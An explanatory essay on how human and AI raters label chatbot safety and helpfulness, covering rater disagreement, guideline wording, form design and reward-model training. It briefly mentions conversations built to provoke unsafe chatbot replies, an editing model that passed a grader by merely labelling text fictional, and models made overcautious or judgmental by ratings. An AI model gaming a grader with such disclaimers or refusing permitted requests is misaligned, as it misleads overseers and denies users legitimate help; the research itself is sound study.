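For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations. Most labeling projects use three to five raters per conversation. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, using 16 questions about direct harm, bias, misinformation, political statements and the promotion of things like brands or celebrities. A rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as rating the reply unsafe.

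The researchers dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

In-house safety experts also gave every conversation a gold label. One expert chose the label, and a pool of five checked it. These experts write rater guidelines themselves, so their reading is probably close to what a developer intends. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations (about 105), and the reverse happened on only 4% (about 14). The researchers aimed for an even split between safe and unsafe conversations. If the gold labels were split that way, the crowd rated as safe about 60% of the conversations that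 the experts labeled unsafe.

Part of the gap may arise because "unsafe" covers so much on this form. Promoting a brand can break a company's rule, but few people would call it dangerous. A rater who answers all 16 questions with danger in mind will tend to say "no" to the one about brands.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared crowd and expert labels for 350 such conversations. They traced the disagreements to the dialogue's structure and content and the reasons behind the ratings. They argue against treating the experts' labels as the truth and the crowd's as error, because people's understanding of safety varies with their identity, public opinion and how they interpret the law.

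The size of the crowd also affects the result. If 60% of people would call a reply safe, a panel of five will have a majority for "unsafe" about 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. Aroyo gave a talk about ratings from 123 people, and according to Lucy Smith of the news site AIhub, ambiguity in the data ranged from 23% to 35% with 20 to 50 raters and rose to around 40% with fewer than 20.

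### Working out a rater's rules from the labels

A gold label can show that a rater disagreed with the experts, but not why. To find out why, Oesterling and colleagues built the Annotator Policy Model, a short, readable set of rules that imitates one rater.

The researchers first used a language model to help list features that a conversation might contain, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". A second model marked which features each of the 350 DICES conversations had. The features describe what is in the text but not whether it is harmful, so any judgment has to come from the rater. An algorithm then searched for a few rules, each naming one or more features, that reproduced that rater's labels. The tool predicts "unsafe" if a conversation has all the features in any one rule, and "safe" otherwise.

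Suppose Ana tends to choose "unsafe" when a user says something hateful and the chatbot responds by talking about the weather. The rules fitted to her labels might include "hateful claim AND model: changing the subject". The researchers fitted a similar set of rules to the experts' gold labels. If a rule in Ana's set is missing from the gold set, she and the experts may have read something differently.

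They found three such differences, all involving replies that the experts considered safe:

- Some raters chose "unsafe" when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational error, because the task was to judge only the reply.
- Others rejected replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. They apparently saw this as quietly accepting what the user had said. The researchers attribute this to policy ambiguity, since the policy doesn't settle whether deflecting is good enough.
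- Some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, because these can keep the conversation going. The researchers also blame policy ambiguity here, because the policy doesn't clearly cover this case.

The form's design could have contributed to the operational error. Its first question was about whether the whole conversation was legible, and the later ones were about the last reply. A rater who missed the switch would keep judging the whole conversation.

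These classifications are uncertain because, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, their tool shows which raters disagree and about what, but not why. A rater who marks down a polite reply to a racist may have misunderstood the task or may believe that a chatbot should end such a conversation.

The three patterns also leave most of the gap between crowd and experts unexplained. In all three, raters were stricter than the experts, but the crowd's majority was usually more lenient than the experts. The readings that made raters miss what the experts saw may matter more to a developer.

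The researchers did find differences between groups that look like disagreements about values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot later gave a kind reply about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

### How well the rules imitate a rater

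Oesterling and colleagues tested the method mainly on AI graders. They had five language models label replies from two safety datasets, fitted both the rules described above and a weighted checklist of features to each grader's labels, and checked the predictions on held-out labels. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%. They claim more than 80% in the abstract, but only five of the 20 results for AI graders are above that. The rules were also better at recognizing safe replies than unsafe ones. In the dataset on drugs and weapons, the rules identified between 47% and 78% of the replies that a grader had marked unsafe.

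In another test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered this known difference. They also had a model edit out the features that had made a reply look unsafe, then checked whether the grader changed its label. The tool and the grader agreed on most of the edited replies, but the editing model sometimes just added a note saying that the text was fictional.

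These tests support the method for AI graders, which labeled far more items than a person could. Each human rater in DICES labeled only 350 conversations, so a rule may be based on just a few of them. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as all 43,050 ratings, which would include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped, so some of the apparent misreadings could come from people who were rating without paying attention.

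The AI graders also disagreed with one another. Each pair labeled 10% to 20% of the drugs and weapons replies differently, even when both models came from the same developer. One reply that split them explained how to make a floor slippery with water or wax, which someone could use to hurt a person or to make a slide for children.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest that people would differ even more, and that relabeling the BeaverTails data with new raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. That estimate is rough because the graders were told only to label the text "safe" or "unsafe", while the BeaverTails raters had 14 categories of harm and two months of calibration. The 10% to 20% figure is better evidence of how much interpretations of "safe" vary without a policy.

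### What people count as harmful

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people use their own values to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. The scale had only two fixed points, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children across borders at 100. To get borderline cases, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected mostly from the middle of the range.

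Raters gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and relatively low ratings to requests with psychological or social risks. So they seem to have read "harmful" mainly as "likely to lead to immediate, tangible damage". That is narrower than the InstructGPT instructions, which list psychological and social harm alongside physical harm. A developer that wants to cover psychological and social harm, but simply asks raters to mark what is harmful, may therefore get labels that underweight both.

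The raters' own traits made a smaller difference. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data lies between requests, which limits how much traits could explain, and that including traits still improved their models. Even so, a developer couldn't use a person's demographic details to predict their rating of a particular request.

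### Raters' beliefs and the word "toxic"

Beliefs predict labels much better in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five were anti-Black but contained no swearing; one of these asked why there is no white history month. Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

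People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). People who thought hate speech does real harm rated the same posts as more offensive (0.45), and those who valued unrestricted speech rated them as less offensive (−0.39). Race mattered less than these beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

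A correlation of −0.51 means the racism score accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people. This isn't directly comparable to the 2.3% in *PluriHarms*, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over several similar posts, which removes much of the noise.

They also ran a study closer to an ordinary labeling project, with 571 posts and six raters per post. The link with racist beliefs was in the same direction but weaker, and valuing free speech no longer had a clear effect on how offensive people found the posts.

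Raters who were conservative or held more racist beliefs were more likely to find African American English toxic. Conservatives and people with traditional values also reacted more strongly to swearing. One explanation is that some people call a post toxic because of what it implies about a group, however politely it is written, while others call it toxic because it is crude or breaks the norms of standard English. Under the second reading, a friendly post full of slang can seem worse than a polite one questioning whether Black people deserve equal treatment.

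The researchers compared the ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used automatic toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of other people. The detector may have been trained on labels from people who read "toxic" as "crude", but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's own perceptions and gave them no definition to apply. The study shows that if a developer leaves the meaning of "toxic" to its raters, the labels will partly depend on which beliefs are common among the people it hires. It doesn't show that raters ignore written rules, and it didn't test whether instructions that impose one reading would weaken the effect.

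### Liking an answer

"Helpful" is harder to study this way because people want different things from an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which people scored replies on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart.

Some of these cases suggest that a person can switch between ideas of what makes a reply good. One user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored the reply 100 one time and 50 another. The advice was useful if she was thinking about cooking, but it ignored her request. Another person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Neutrality could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone also gave scores of 63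 and 85 to a reply that agreed with their view of people who lead insurrections, perhaps because they liked being agreed with but weren't sure that a chatbot should do it.

A single score can't separate these considerations or show whether a rater preferred an answer for its content, length, neat formatting or confident tone. To isolate the effect of length, for example, researchers would have to show people a short and a long version of the same content. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, or telling raters how to weigh them if one overall score is necessary.

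### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Competing standards do not explain every case. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she had no opinion and gave a number because the task required one.

In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers often bore little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no fixed opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Other research found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate, though the two are the same.

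Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort ratings into four kinds. They would discard ratings with no attitude behind them, interpret preferences constructed on the spot with caution, and fix the task when it causes mistakes. They would ask whose view should count only when the ratings reflect genuine preferences. They argue that developers should check that ratings express raters' values before debating how to combine those values.

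Raters' labels may also differ for a reason other than operational error, policy ambiguity or value disagreement. Ana and Ben may give different labels even though neither made a mistake, has a settled reading of the rule or holds a firm view. If Ana would have agreed with Ben on another day, clarifying the policy for her or consulting her values would accomplish little.

The evidence that raters often lack an opinion is weaker than the argument. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases by their own judgment, and put 25 in the group with no attitude. They had selected cases that were already inconsistent, so these can't show how common this is among raters. Their estimates for similar pairs in general also vary widely. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points, compared with 55% in a check on nearly 44,000 pairs. Raters might also have scored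 the same greeting differently because they saw it next to different rival replies.

They also looked at differently worded requests in *PluriHarms* that they judged equivalent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Among all ratings of equivalent pairs, 17% differed by more than 30 points. There were only three such pairs, and one researcher judged them equivalent. To someone who knows little about reactors, maximizing power sounds like ordinary engineering, so the rater may have had a firm view about sabotage but failed to recognize it in the second request.

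### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. The abstract presents this as a result from two datasets, but the harm analysis uses only *PluriHarms*.

The details don't quite match the headline figure either. The researchers simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both simulations, though the researchers don't say so. Removing inconsistent raters alone appears to change about 11% of the labels.

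The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent raters. If the two groups are the same size, removing one shifts the overall average by about half that gap.

The measure of inconsistency raises a bigger problem. The researchers grouped each rater's prompts by theme and calculated how much the rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same scores at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

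Suppose Ana and Ben each rate five requests about drugs. Ana objects to the subject and gives 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80. Ben gives 5 to a question about treating an overdose, 95 to one about making a drug, and 20, 50 and 80 to the other three. The variance is 14 for Ana's scores and 1,170 for Ben's. Dividing each by the variance of randomly grouped scores, say 1,000 for both raters, gives a ratio of 0.01 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben. By this measure, Ana is very consistent and Ben is less consistent than random, though Ben may have read the requests more carefully.

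Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to harmful, so a careful rater should often give very different ratings to prompts on the same theme. Consistent raters may have given higher harm ratings because they object to whole subjects and so score even the mild requests high. If so, researchers who filter out the less consistent raters would be selecting one reading of "harmful" and presenting it as better data.

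Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce better reward models. Their more direct proposal is to show raters some items twice. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Ben would presumably pass this check, because he would give the overdose question a low score both times.

### Reducing disagreement or keeping it

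Developers can try to reduce disagreement among raters, or they can keep it by recording how many people gave each answer. How a reward model handles split ratings is a separate question.

The case for reducing disagreement among raters is strongest when they stand in for the designers, a role Coyne calls extension. A chatbot also has to respond somehow when a user says the Earth is flat. If 55% of raters accept a change of subject and 45% don't, the developer can't tell from that split whether to allow it.

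Aroyo, Li and their colleagues want to preserve disagreement among raters. A majority vote gives a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split the same label, although the first shows real controversy and the second hardly any. It also hides minorities who consistently see a harm that others miss. Li and colleagues found that safety models adapted to individuals predicted people's harm ratings significantly better, though there was still a lot of room for improvement.

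Oesterling and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. The resulting system would flag whatever any of these groups considers unsafe. But the added rules can only make the system stricter, so a group that finds the majority too strict would gain nothing. With enough groups, the system might flag a large share of harmless replies.

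The study by Sap and colleagues poses a harder problem for anyone who wants to keep every view. Its raters disagreed systematically about anti-Black posts because of sincere beliefs, so their disagreement would pass most tests for a genuine preference. A toxicity filter adapted to people with racist beliefs would let more of those posts through. Most developers would rightly refuse to build one, but they would be relying on a judgment about racism that can't be derived from statistics about raters. Sap and colleagues recommend reporting ratings together with information about the raters' identities and beliefs, which would at least let developers see whose interpretation they are about to adopt.

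## Experiments that change the wording of the instructions

Sap and colleagues left open whether firmer instructions would bring raters with different beliefs closer together. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning raters to different versions of the instructions and having every group label the same items. Random assignment spreads strict and lenient raters across all the groups, so a difference in labels too large to be chance must come from the instructions.

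### Inviting opinions or imposing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two ways to instruct raters. The descriptive paradigm asks for raters' own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. The prescriptive paradigm asks raters to apply a single view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a filter to enforce its own rules needs prescriptive ones. These aims roughly match the roles Coyne calls evidence and extension. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to projects that don't choose between the paradigms, because the resulting labels are neither a proper record of opinions nor a consistent application of one rule.

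To illustrate the difference, the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers took these tweets from an older dataset, choosing only those on which the original three raters had split two to one.

| Group | What the raters read | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
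|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's definition of hate speech was abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one. This definition did not improve agreement. The control and descriptive groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues think people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

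The kappas imply that the prescriptive group gave the rarer label, presumably "hateful", about 17% of the time, and the other groups about 20%. If so, the guidelines mostly got people to label the same tweets hateful, and hardly changed how many they labeled that way.

In the published prompts, the prescriptive group also read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that raters should disregard their feelings. The control group's prompt didn't include that sentence. It probably explains little of the gain, since it doesn't tell raters what counts as hateful, but the experiment can't rule out that it explains more.

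### What the higher agreement proves

Without a calibration session, 20 strangers reached a kappa of 0.78, which is higher than most figures from professional rating projects. This is strong evidence against the idea that raters always apply their own values regardless of the guidelines.

Agreement among the raters is weaker evidence that they understood the guidelines as the writers did. Röttger and colleagues compared the raters with one another and reported no comparison with an answer key, so a misreading shared by all 20 would not show up in the figures. Raters can also agree when applying a rule that isn't sensible, as the television coders cited by Kraus and Kroll showed.

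The experiment covered one topic and one set of guidelines. Its raters did not have to weigh a helpful answer against a slightly harmful one, although this is a normal part of rating chatbots. Röttger and colleagues accept that even thorough guidelines have gaps where raters must use personal judgment.

### A definition that changed the labels but not the agreement

An older experiment suggests why developers shouldn't judge a wording only by how much raters agree. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 internet users about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. One group saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other saw no definition.

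People who saw no definition of hate speech called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Those who saw the definition called 32.6% hate speech and wanted to ban the same share. Only the difference in bans between the groups was statistically significant. In the group that saw the definition, people gave different answers about whether a tweet was hate speech and whether to ban it in 18 of 500 cases.

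The researchers infer that people partly brought their own opinion into line with the definition. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's rule begins "You may not", so people may have reasoned that a tweet that breaks it should be banned. The definition nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted to ban, but agreement stayed very low, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29 across groups and questions. A developer who looked only at alpha would have concluded that the definition had no effect.

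### Whether a feature is present or a rule is broken

Detailed guidelines often replace one hard question with several easier ones. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether answering the easier questions leads to the same judgment as answering the hard one. They wrote four simple codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code listed three forbidden features. The dog code, for example, excluded dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

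In the descriptive condition, people answered yes or no for each feature and saw no rule. The researchers counted a violation if anyone had answered yes to at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Across the four settings, 3,373 people took part. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each item got 20 labels in each condition.

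The two methods should logically give the same result, but people were more lenient when judging a violation. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The gap was statistically significant for 38% of individual meal pictures, and for 63% of the meal pictures that people disagreed about.

Combining three answers gives a person three chances to report a violation, which could inflate the descriptive figure. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that telling people what the features were for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, didn't close the gap. In a smaller check, the order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference.

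One suggested explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly judging that a dog violates the rules could make its owner lose an apartment, whereas wrongly calling it large is a factual error. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were also harsher, wrongly reporting violations more often in all four settings when tested against people's direct judgments. Their loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

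A developer could cause this effect without noticing. Suppose 55 of 100 raters answer yes when asked whether "Hurting people is wrong" contains moral criticism. If the gap is 15 points, as it was for some of these codes, only 40 would say that the sentence breaks the rule against judgmental refusals. The majority label would flip even though the policy stayed the same. Facebook's information-first review also bases decisions on answers about features, but its moderators knew what the answers were for.

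Which question is better depends on the developer's goal. A developer that wants a model to judge violations as people do should ask people about violations, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. If it wants its rule applied strictly, raters' leniency is a departure from the policy, and questions about features may work better.

### The same definitions on different screens

The layout of a labeling form can also change the labels people choose. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

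People who saw "hate speech," "offensive language" and "neither" as options on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who checked all their tweets first for hate speech and then for offensive language marked 33.5%, and those who did the two rounds in the opposite order marked 31.8%. People using the single screen also marked the fewest tweets as offensive, 51.6% compared with as many as 59.0% with other layouts. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

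The majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately on hate speech, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have appeared even with identical layouts, because each majority came from only three people. The study didn't run any layout twice, so the amount is unknown. The difference of nearly 7 points in the share of hate speech is more reliable. Similarly, a form that lists "judgmental" as one of ten boxes may get fewer ticks for it than a form that asks about it separately, even with an identical definition.

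### Finding the hard cases before labeling starts

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes a three-stage workflow for finding and fixing unclear instructions. In the first stage, workers read a draft of the instructions, search the internet for examples the draft doesn't settle, and give each a short tag. In the second, the person who commissioned the work chooses some of these examples and decides how to label them. In the third, other workers label the data using instructions that include those decisions.

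The researchers tested it on pictures, starting with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" The workers found some ambiguities that the researchers hadn't expected. One submitted a photo of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which turned out to be a real term for small breeds. Another submitted a photo of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

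The researchers created six tasks from three questions, each with two intended meanings. For instance, in "Is there a fake dog?", a fake dog could be an animal that people confuse with a dog, such as a wolf, or a statue or toy. Nine people labeled each picture under each version of the instructions. Average accuracy across the six tasks was 72% with no examples, 78% with randomly chosen examples, 86% with pictures of ambiguous cases, and 89% with only the tags for those cases.

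Examples helped more when the intended meaning was surprising. When "fake dog" meant wolves and foxes, accuracy rose from 48% without examples to 82% with pictures and tags. When "toy dog" meant a children's toy, people were already 93% accurate without examples, so they had little room to improve. Workers also generalized sensibly to cases the instructions didn't mention. In a task that counted only real animals, workers who were told that robot dogs don't count learned to reject stuffed toys as well.

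Random examples sometimes made answers less accurate. In the task where wolves and foxes were supposed to count as dogs, 37% of answers about those animals were right without examples, but only 15% were right with random examples. Two of the six tasks had ambiguous pictures that a majority of nine workers got wrong even with random examples, so hiring more workers wouldn't have fixed the labels.

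These figures make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers wrote the intended meanings, chose the examples and set the correct answers, so the test measures how well the examples taught the researchers' categories. A developer's staff might not agree on the rulings. Pictures of dogs are also easier to sort than refusals. But the method takes little effort. Before labeling starts, a developer could ask 15 raters each to write a refusal that might or might not be "judgmental", and someone would very likely come up with Ben's sentence.

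### Revising the guidelines during a project

Many teams revise their guidelines between batches and then report how agreement changed. These reports are weaker evidence because they have no comparison group, and the annotators gain experience and talk to each other in the meantime.

Agreement does not always rise after guidelines are revised. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators' agreement improved over three batches, most of all on which words to highlight, after the researchers had rewritten that part of the guidelines. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial abstracts, the average kappa was 0.748 with the original guidelines and 0.738 with the revised ones, but annotators applied the revised guidelines to abstracts from a different collection, which may have been harder.

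Feedback can improve agreement between raters without any change in the wording of the instructions. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students agreed on 61% of their first labels. A third person settled their disagreements, and the students saw the corrected labels before starting the next batch. By the final batch they agreed on 86%.

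Practice alone seems to raise agreement less, at least on subjective tasks. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes people who labeled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. They became faster, but their alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance.

### What raters believe about the model

Instructions may also affect labels by changing what raters think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with two possible routes, a quick one along the edge of a cliff and a slower, safe one. The quick route is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the car will still make mistakes after training, a rater who prefers the quick route is teaching it to drive where a mistake is fatal.

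Their model of a rater's choice uses the reward model's formula but multiplies the gap between the two scores by a constant, α, which sets how consistently the rater picks the better clip. A clip's score, S, measures how much better its actions are than what the car would otherwise do, assuming it continues to drive as the rater imagines. S for the same clip will differ between a rater who imagines an expert driver and one who imagines a beginner, even if they agree on what good driving is.

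The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, a mistaken belief about one action lowers the trained system's expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the size of the mistake and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, an agent that made no random moves earned 7.9 when the simulated rater knew this, and 3.5 when the rater assumed that half its moves were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested.

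They then tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. Some participants watched a video of a car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a person from the crash group would be more cautious than a person from the good-driving group in about 65% of random pairings.

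Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also includes only 46 people per group out of the 259 who took part, mostly because many failed the attention checks, and it uses only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore only modestly supports the claim that beliefs matter, and it tested a video rather than a written instruction.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes the related claim that users' evaluations of chatbots reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If so, raters' expectations could matter for text as well. A rater who thinks a chatbot often invents drug doses might prefer the answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, while one who trusts it might prefer the answer that gives the dose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits or regularly showing them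 its current behavior. Few public guidelines do either.

### How much text is enough

The length of the instructions seems to matter less than whether they settle the cases that raters disagree on. Röttger's one-sentence definition didn't settle them, and the detailed guidelines apparently did. In Pradhan's study, a few well-chosen tags did better than random pictures, and adding the pictures to the tags made no difference on average (89% with or without them). Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, cite earlier work in which concrete examples helped human raters mainly when they lacked relevant knowledge. Their own tests changed only the rubrics given to AI graders. Representative examples and added context raised the graders' agreement with human ratings, while more complex rubrics tended to lower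 it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarified rubrics made AI graders agree more with one another but not with people.

None of these experiments shows how long guidelines can get before they stop helping human raters. Testing this would require giving groups of people the same items with successively longer guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues tested only a single sentence and a full set of guidelines.

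Comparisons between projects are at best weak evidence of how guideline length affects agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* lists guideline lengths for seven tasks. The task with the longest guidelines, about 27,500 characters, had the lowest agreement. At least four of the five annotators chose the same label for only 45% of its items, compared with 90% for the task with the shortest guidelines, about 3,900 characters. But the items in the task with the longest guidelines averaged 2,700 characters, while those in the other text tasks averaged under 300, and harder tasks probably get longer guidelines. Two other tasks had guidelines of about 4,500 characters each, and at least four annotators agreed on 61% of items in one and 80% in the other, so length is a poor predictor of agreement even among short guidelines.

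Raters also have limited time. Guidelines of 27,500 characters run to roughly 4,600 words and take about 20 minutes to read. A rater with a few minutes per item can't reread them each time, so any part she doesn't remember or look up has no effect on her label.

A developer could test how long its own policy should be fairly cheaply. Röttger's experiment needed 12,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100 hours and cost £1,600 at the researchers' minimum pay of £16 an hour. The developer could give three groups of 20 raters a short, a medium and a long version of its rule on judgmental refusals and have them label the same 200 refusals. Its policy writers would also have to label the refusals, or the test would measure only whether the raters agree with one another.

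## Training experiments: what reaches the model

Experiments on wording measure only the labels. Developers also need to know whether differences in those labels affect the trained model, because a reward model pools thousands of judgments and reinforcement learning then exaggerates some of the patterns in them. Few studies have traced raters' judgments into a model, and most of those changed several variables at once.

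### Two readings in one score

The formula that turns the gap between two scores into the chance of a rater preferring one response is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Solved for the gap, it shows what a reward model will learn if a share *p* of raters prefer response A to response B:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call the right-hand side the log-odds of preference. It is 0 for an even split and grows as the raters become more united.

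Let A be the bare refusal and B the refusal that adds "Hurting people is wrong." If every rater shares Ana's reading, perhaps 95% choose A and the rest choose B by mistake. The gap is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Suppose instead that, under the same policy text, 60% of raters share Ana's reading and choose A 95% of the time, while the other 40% share Ben's and choose A only 10% of the time. The overall share choosing A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%, and the gap falls to 0.45.

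A still scores higher, so a chatbot trained hard enough would still mostly give the bare refusal. But the smaller gap makes it easier for another difference between the responses to put B ahead. Suppose that on another request the moralizing refusal is also clearer, and earns an extra point for that. The bare refusal would still score 1.94 higher if the original gap were 2.94, but 0.55 lower if it were 0.45. If fewer than about 47% of raters shared Ana's reading, B would score higher even without the extra point.

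A reward model would learn the same gap from a team whose raters all shared Ana's reading but thought the two refusals were almost equally good. If five raters from the mixed team judge each such pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 70% of the pairs and the gap rises to 0.85.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

In the 2024 OpenAI study behind the rule against judgmental refusals, Mu and colleagues also compared human safety ratings with a more mechanical method because they had run into problems with the ratings. In one experiment, raters ranked responses to requests about self-harm, and some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help a user in another country. The researchers write that raters fall back on personal biases when instructions aren't specific enough, and that the resulting model may be overcautious or judgmental.

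The hotline case shows how raters can fill a gap in the instructions in a way nobody intended. But Mu and colleagues don't report how many raters did this, or whether any trained model gave out the number. The raters may also have understood the instructions but pictured an American user.

The method splits the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology," "it contains judgmental language" or "it complies with at least part of the request." Rules then specify which combinations of these are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request.

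A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. To write the grader's instructions, the researchers labeled 518 responses themselves and revised the instructions by hand until the grader's answers matched theirs well. The largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6% on these responses. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's reward for a response is roughly

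total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone. Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the response is judgmental, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated responses whose correct ranking followed from the rules, and penalized every pair in which the better response did not score at least one point higher.

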